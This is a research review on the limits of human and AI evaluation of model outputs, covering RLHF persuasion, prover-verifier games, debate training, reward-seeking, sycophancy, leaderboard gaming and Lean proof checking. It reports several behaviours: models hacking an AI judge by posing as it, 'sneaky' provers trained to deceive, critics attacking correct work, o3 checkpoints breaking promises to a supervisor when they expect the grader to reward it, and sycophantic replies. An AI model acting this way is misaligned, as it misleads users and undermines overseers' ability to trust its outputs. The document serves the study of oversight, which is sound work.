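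It is not yet clear whether ordinary RLHF teaches such persuasion. The rise in accuracy from 49% to 72% shows that a better-informed model can learn to be right instead. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would find the model's remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. Before training, the model gave 51 wrong answers per hundred, and if people approved 47% of those, they would approve about 24. After training it gave 28, so even if people approved 70% of them, they would approve about 20.

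*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On questions about politics, weasel words became about 10% more frequent and empty rhetoric about 6%. These figures measure how the model wrote, so they don't show that anyone came to believe something false.

### Correct solutions that people can't follow

To avoid the risks of rewarding approval, developers might reward only correctness where they have an answer key. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible.

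Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They could do this reliably for the model's original solutions, but they became slower and less accurate as its training went on. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most. More time might have helped, but perhaps not much with solutions that were mostly unintelligible. Because the model's reward didn't depend on a reader, training did not teach it to persuade anyone or to keep its solutions readable.

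As a remedy, Kirchner and colleagues train a much weaker model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. They then reward the stronger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided the solutions are correct when the prover is in its "helpful" role and wrong when it is in its "sneaky" role. They then retrain the verifier from scratch on a mixture that includes the latest sneaky solutions, and repeat the cycle.

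The prover's reward depends partly on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. A correct solution that scores 0.8 above that average earns 0.8 in the helpful role and loses 0.8 in the sneaky role. If the solution is wrong, the signs are reversed. Any solution at or below the average loses 1 in either role. The prover therefore does best by writing convincing solutions that are correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

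By the end of training, the helpful prover was considerably more accurate than the original model, and people could check its solutions about as well as the original model's. It remained less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The researchers were surprised that training to satisfy a weak model made solutions easier for people to check too.

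The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers acknowledge may be flawed. A developer who used this method would therefore also be training a model to deceive people skilfully. That may be useful for training critics, but the same weights produce both the helpful and the sneaky solutions.

The size of the verifier mattered. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with an equal amount, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too much like itself. The method also needs an answer key to train both models, so the researchers haven't yet shown that it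 works on questions without one.

### Training against an AI judge

Other researchers use a weaker model as the judge during training, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This lets them follow every stage of training, but the judge may miss different mistakes than a person would.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about 67% of the problems itself and was not changed during training. It voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

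With no opponent, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Researchers call this kind of exploitation of a flawed signal reward hacking. A person would probably notice the inserted comments, but the model also relied on unjustified shortcuts and authoritative language, which people may miss.

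The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, an intuitive remedy that is close to how developers often collect human preferences. The judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) also studies AI judges that have no answer key, and points out that the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed one minus the accuracy. The risk from persuasion is therefore greatest on tasks the model does badly. The effect also appeared without training, when Zhou kept whichever of several attempts the judge preferred.

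### Training by debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was an early test of debate as a training method. Training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single consultant to persuade the judge produced no such gain. But the experimenters assigned each debater its side, so the result doesn't show whether debate training makes a model choose correct answers.

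Kenton and colleagues let the model choose. In their debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as they were at the start, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing.

| | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
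| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the known answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is about 45% of the difference between the first and last rows. Maintaining accuracy as training continues matters more, because without an answer key a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop.

This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. But a word limit can also stop a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

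The critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, and telling it to be honest made no difference. One set of instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge, although the solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations.

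In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with access to the known answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A critic that knows the right answer may therefore still fail to help, and people might not accept a correct objection either.

In an experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, the critic learned to take advantage of the judge. The solver became more accurate on maths problems, but the critic learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version, it agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge, a small Llama model, rejected more and more correct solutions.

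The solver could still improve because, under the reward formula given earlier, right answers get more reward on average as long as the judge approves them more often than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues reported their main results from a single random starting point, so other runs might give different results.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results partly because Wells and colleagues' solver could already do most of its task and had little room to think before answering. But in both experiments, the critic attacked sound work when it was rewarded for doing so. Carro and colleagues still consider it an open problem to stop models from exploiting the judge. Maths is also a favourable test for debate because each problem has a definite answer. Debate is most needed on questions without definite answers, where it may be harder to tell plausible arguments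 from sound ones.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model might learn particular tricks that win approval, or it might learn the more general strategy of predicting what its grader will approve of. The general strategy would be harder to notice, because the model would behave well whenever it predicted that the grader would reward good behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. These versions had been trained to solve tasks but had no safety training. The grader was an automated process that scored the model's work, so this is evidence about pleasing graders in general and only indirectly about pleasing people.

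The researchers used training to give two copies of the model different information about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped these preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have worked less well, because capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test.

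Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, though it could finish its coding task only by using that tool.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by nearly 70 late in training. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they made it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. In a second test, in which the model could falsify records, the gap was also much larger for the late version.

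Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or European law. Preferences changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to everything they read. However, the trend was weak on some sets of tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the documents caused it.

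A model that already cheats on tests seems to follow the grader's preferences in other ways too. In an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat, the grader's supposed preference shifted one coding habit by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the same kind of training raised the average effect from 2 points to 15.

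This is a problem for anyone who tries to correct a model by rewarding honest answers. A model that is honest only because it expects a reward will give the same answers as an honest model as long as the grader can tell which answers are honest. The two would differ on questions where the grader is easy to fool, and evaluators can't find those questions by looking at the answers they already judge well.

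## What ratings from users and annotators reward

In the experiments so far, researchers usually asked people whether an answer was correct. Most of the ratings that companies collect instead record whether someone liked a reply, or which of two replies they preferred. People may like a reply because it is correct, but also because it is clear, friendly or long, or because it doesn't refuse. When both replies are wrong, the rater still picks one, and training rewards it.

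Ratings also depend on who gives them. Developers pay annotators, give them instructions and can drop those who do careless work. A user who clicks thumbs-up gets no instructions, and may have asked the question because they didn't know the answer. Users know better than annotators whether a reply met their needs, but they also have a stake in it, since it may agree or disagree with something they believe.

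### How much factual errors lower a score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in 900 mostly model-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source material did.

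One likely reason is that factual errors take effort to find. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers scored 0.94 when marking refusals but only 0.64 when marking factual errors. Their general impression of a text also affected their marks. They were more likely to call a reply factually wrong when it had been written for a different request, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

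In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

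Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They also offer preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked for Cohere, whose model was the least assertive for its quality.

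### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, which the researchers then used to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chance of being chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

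The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write two replies to each, one that agreed with it and one that explained why it was wrong. To make the agreeing reply persuasive, they picked the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Flattery is unlikely to explain why they sometimes chose the agreeing reply, because they were judging someone else's conversation. They probably couldn't tell which reply was true.

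The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. In another test, it chose among 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, its choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge. So in about half of these cases, a truthful reply was available but the reward model chose a sycophantic one.

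Those models are now old, but Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta studied the question again with three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They first classified whether the user's claim deserved agreement, since agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. A Gemini model did the grading and matched human labels on about 92% of test cases. The gap in the table is how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

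| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Crowdworkers playing the user | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| Both replies equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People preferred the more agreeable of two replies about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, which weakens the claim that models generally learn to flatter from ratings. But a model trained on many such cases might still learn that agreement is rewarded, and so agree with users who are wrong.

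The exception is the +23.4 for website users who had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. These people were voting on replies to their own messages, so they may have liked being told they were right. The datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models, so the comparison can't establish that explanation, but experiments give it some support. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which people who talked to a sycophantic AI became more certain of their views, rated its replies as higher quality and were more willing to use it again.

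### Leaderboards and style control

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, opened in 2023. Anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Developers care about the resulting ranking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

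Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Each model has a strength β, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, and a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53% of the time.

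In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control, which adds a term for differences in presentation:

P(A wins) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ*z*).

Here *z* measures a difference in style between the two replies. For length, it is the difference divided by their combined length, so replies of 520 and 500 tokens give a *z* of 0.02, while replies of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. γ is the same for every model and captures how much voters favour that feature in general. If a model wins mainly by writing long replies, γ accounts for much of its success and its β falls. The first version also covered headers, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*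 later added emoji and emotional tone.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis, covers 137,293 French votes on Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. It found that voters favoured bold text and varied vocabulary, even after accounting for length and for which model wrote the reply. One standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%. These effects are modest, but they add up over many votes. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The live site makes its own adjustment, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first.

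The adjusted ranking may not measure substance better than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with capability tests that don't use votes. On the broadest test, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after adjusting for language and length as well. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, though each difference could be due to chance. In the smaller arena described in *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer reply won 72% of decisive votes, but style control only changed the correlation between votes and benchmark progress from 0.73 to 0.72.

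Style control may therefore remove some real quality along with the bias. A reply that explains its reasoning is longer, and may also be better. Votes alone can't show which is happening. Suppose voters choose the more heavily formatted of two replies 60% of the time, whether or not it is correct:

| Formatted replies that are right | Plain replies that are right | Chosen replies that are right |
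|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% | 68% |

Choosing at random would give 70% accuracy in every row. The same preference for formatting raises accuracy in the first case, makes no difference in the second and lowers it in the third, but the votes look identical. Researchers could tell these cases apart only if they knew which replies were correct. To find out whether formatting itself causes the votes, they would need an experiment that varies the formatting while keeping the content fixed.

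In the French data, extra bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one message, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after several. People may look past formatting once they have read more. But users choose whether to continue, so those who do may differ from those who vote after one message.

### The disputes of 2025

In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its Llama 4 Maverick entry "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison 2025). Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also reproduces, had advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, but Meta had not said that the score came from a different version from the one people could download.

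Arena then published more than 2,000 of the votes. The Decoder (2025) reports that the customised model's replies were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The ordinary version ranked far lower, in 32nd place according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Tuning a model for voters can evidently move it far up the ranking. These findings don't show whether the customised version was right more or less often.

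Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch, and that developers could withhold all but their best result. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and believed that Arena showed them to voters too rarely.

Choosing the best result helps a developer even if the variants are identical, because chance affects each score. To show this, the researchers secretly entered two copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a developer who publishes the highest score is exploiting that chance variation. With margins of about 21 points, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes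 each, and points out that it disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that when a developer has tested more than ten variants at once, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

New votes don't remove the advantage of choosing a variant that voters really prefer. Two different versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap less likely to be chance. Arena argues that any lasting gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is reasonable if "better" means more popular with voters. The Maverick case shows that such a model may also write longer replies with more emoticons.

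### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

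A small change in the weight given to user feedback can be enough to make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the flattering reply scores 0.2 lower on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. If feedback counts for 10% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher by 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13. If it counts for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.01.

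Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

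The trial with users was a weak check on this particular change. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on these measures even if its replies have not improved.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking a launch over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This should help when users eventually notice the consequences of bad advice, but not when they never discover the error.

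The case is good evidence that a developer can train on approval, measure approval and miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings alone, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also published no figures on whether the updated model was wrong more often.

### Would people notice if their choice changed?

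In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people keep track of the preferences they report. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF and explained half of their choices in writing. For four pairs per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these 200 cases, participants didn't mention the swap in their explanation. One participant had chosen a reply about why people call Lucifer the morning star, but then described the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

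The 91% figure probably overstates how often people failed to notice the swap. Nobody asked them whether the page was right, and some may have assumed they had misclicked. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The figure also isn't an error rate for training data, since annotation software doesn't normally reverse people's choices. But the result suggests that an annotator's written reasons are poor evidence of why they chose a reply.

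The participants' low agreement with the dataset's original labels is more relevant to training. They agreed only 56% of the time, when choosing at random would give 50%. If annotators choose independently and are equally consistent on every pair, 56% agreement means that each picks the reply most annotators prefer only about two-thirds of the time.

Wu tested the effect of unreliable labels by reversing some at random and training reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a developer might not notice the errors. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between that model's scores for preferred and rejected replies, while halving the gap for a larger model took about 33%. Reversing labels on close comparisons harmed the models far more than reversing the same number on clear ones, and annotators are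 presumably least consistent on close comparisons.

In the smaller model, the correlation between a reply's length and its reward also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed at random. These reversals added no preference for long replies. In the simple calculation earlier, where training used people's verdicts directly, random errors only slowed learning. When a reward model is first trained on people's verdicts, random errors can also change what training rewards, because the reward model relies more on length as the labels become less informative.

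## How experts check AI-written proofs, code and research

A developer who doubts ordinary raters' verdicts can pay experts instead, but some recent AI work is hard even for experts to check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, on research questions that few people outside each specialty could follow. How much experts can establish about such work depends largely on how much of the checking a machine can do. A machine can do most of the checking for a formal proof, some for a computer program, and very little for a research proposal.

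### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and assumptions it was given. A proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, so nobody has to read the proof. Confident or fluent writing sways human judges but doesn't affect the kernel's check.

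The guarantee covers only the statement as someone wrote it in Lean, which may not be what mathematicians meant. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) calls this the semantic gap. Kevin Buzzard illustrates it with Fermat's Last Theorem in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. In a natural two-line version of the theorem, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. That version is false in Lean, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

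Someone would soon notice that mistake, because the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote the theorem for positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to zero. No such numbers exist, so Lean would accept a trivial proof. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue in *ProofGate* that the published success rates of theorem-proving models count genuine proofs together with proofs of empty statements like this one and of statements that don't match the original.

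Reading the statement can itself be a large job. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem listing the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and formalizing it exposed errors in the published arguments that human reviewers had missed. Most of the errors were minor, and the theorem was still true.

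Confirming that Axiom's statement is the right one is harder. It depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, including those of the exceptional groups called sporadic groups. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the statement's list of simple groups, so the statement would be false and could not be proved. A mistake that only added an extra entry might not prevent a proof, since every simple group would still be on the list.

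Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees a paper with checked code could easily assume that it does. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes this as a second bottleneck that emerges as Lean code becomes easier to produce.

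Running the check can be difficult. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. The checking software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits one to derive a contradiction, which can then be used to prove any statement. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault within about three hours and a remaining mismatch five days later. The false proof also relied on an option that makes Lean trust its compiler as well as its kernel, which anyone would have seen by listing the proof's assumptions.

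### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The company gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who kept it private while they checked it. The committee included David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on that force, and Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem.

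Douglas, Gross and colleagues say in their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. Earlier that month, Douglas and colleagues had been comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The proof checker, Lean, could not have revealed the weakness, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid.

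Experts can also find that they worded a problem more loosely than they intended. According to Scientific American, the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is solved as written. But the solution relies on an outside force acting on the fluid, and the problem many experts have in mind includes no such force.

### Credit

A proof can be valid and still present other people's ideas as new. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. In August 2026, experts who read an OpenAI paper of nearly 250 pages also said that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

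Noticing a missing citation depends on having a reader who knows the uncited work. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, several solutions to a geometry problem closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz. They even reused his labels, and two did not cite him. The referees noticed, but one of them was evidently Schwartz.

A reader without the relevant background may not be able to tell whether an idea is new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen asks whether some wider theory would have made the proof's technique an obvious choice, and admits to having no idea. Yuen questioned ChatGPT for an hour without finding out. An expert who can't connect a technique to existing work also can't tell who should be credited for it.

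These accounts of individual results show that particular faults occur and that well-placed experts can find them, but not how common the faults are. Most of the 722 papers don't attract committees as famous problems do. Buzzard writes on Xena that nobody has yet made the necessary checks for many of them, though he has no reason to think the papers would fail. Journalists are also more likely to report a dispute than an uneventful review, which makes faults look more common than they are. Errors that every reader missed go unreported, which makes faults look less common.

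### Passing the tests and passing review

Like a formal statement, a program's tests check only what somebody thought to write down, but they are weaker because they cover only some inputs. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared tests with human review in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, models try to fix reported problems in open-source software, and a fix counts as successful if it passes the project's tests. METR showed nearly 300 AI-written fixes to maintainers of three of the projects, who would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

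Some of the rejected fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. A test score therefore overstates how much of the work a project could use as it stands. Maintainers may also reject working code because it will be hard to maintain, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing programs gave wrong results.

The maintainers were imperfect judges too. When METR showed them human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only about two-thirds. The estimate of one half allows for this strictness. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after comments, as human contributors normally would, so METR doesn't claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

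### Experts grading proofs written in prose

Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, so people have to check them by reading. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems, mostly at high-school level. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, usually with an official solution at hand, and could decline to grade a proof they found too convoluted.

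Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proof attempts included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3.

Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904,

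which gives *p* ≈ 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues take this as the error rate of a single judge. But they also report that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so the mistakes were concentrated among the wrong proofs. These made up 57% of the collection. If every disagreement was of this kind, each judge approved a share *m* of the wrong proofs, where

0.57 × 2*m*(1 − *m*) = 0.096,

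so *m* is about 9%. That is a low false positive rate compared with most in the earlier experiments.

Both calculations leave out errors that neither judge noticed. If another 5% of the proofs contained mistakes too subtle for either judge to notice, the judges would still have agreed 90.4% of the time, but each would have been wrong about twice as often as estimated.

Errors in the human verdicts also make AI graders harder to assess. GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 89.3% of a test set, or 90.8% when its answer was decided by a vote across five attempts, which Dekoninck and colleagues call human-level. If about 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, a perfect grader would match only about 95% of them, and a model that missed the same errors as the human graders would seem more accurate than it is. Three of the four models that graded their own proofs were less accurate on them than on other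 models' proofs.

Partway through the project, the judges began to receive an AI-written list of possible problems with each proof, without a verdict. They said the lists made them faster and better at spotting errors. Their agreement with the model's verdicts did not change significantly, which is some evidence that they weren't simply deferring to the model. The researchers did not measure whether the judges' accuracy improved.

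### Refereeing research-level proofs

First Proof comes closer to the limits of what experts can check. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released ten research questions whose answers only the contributors knew, and left the grading to informal discussion. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) added ten problems and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Two or three of them checked each solution without knowing which of four AI systems had written it.

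The editors rated 5 of the 39 solutions essentially flawless, judged that 12 needed minor revisions and 3 needed major ones, and rejected 19. They told referees to call a revision minor if they would trust another expert to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

Many solutions gave the routine steps in detail but skipped the hardest one, calling it standard or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. One solution to a geometry problem quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

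Another error was harder to see. A solution to a probability problem cited a real result that holds "almost everywhere", meaning that there can be exceptions with probability zero, but claimed that it held everywhere. The problem was difficult only because of those exceptions. All three referees rejected the solution, but the editors comment that a non-expert would have struggled to pinpoint the mistake.

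Sometimes the referees could not finish checking a solution without doing new research. One solution relied on a supposedly known fact about matroids, which are abstract structures that generalize independence, but the referees found that it was not in the literature. They thought it was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but came up with only some ideas. They debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Because they couldn't say whether the claim was true, they based their verdict on how hard the gap would be to fill.

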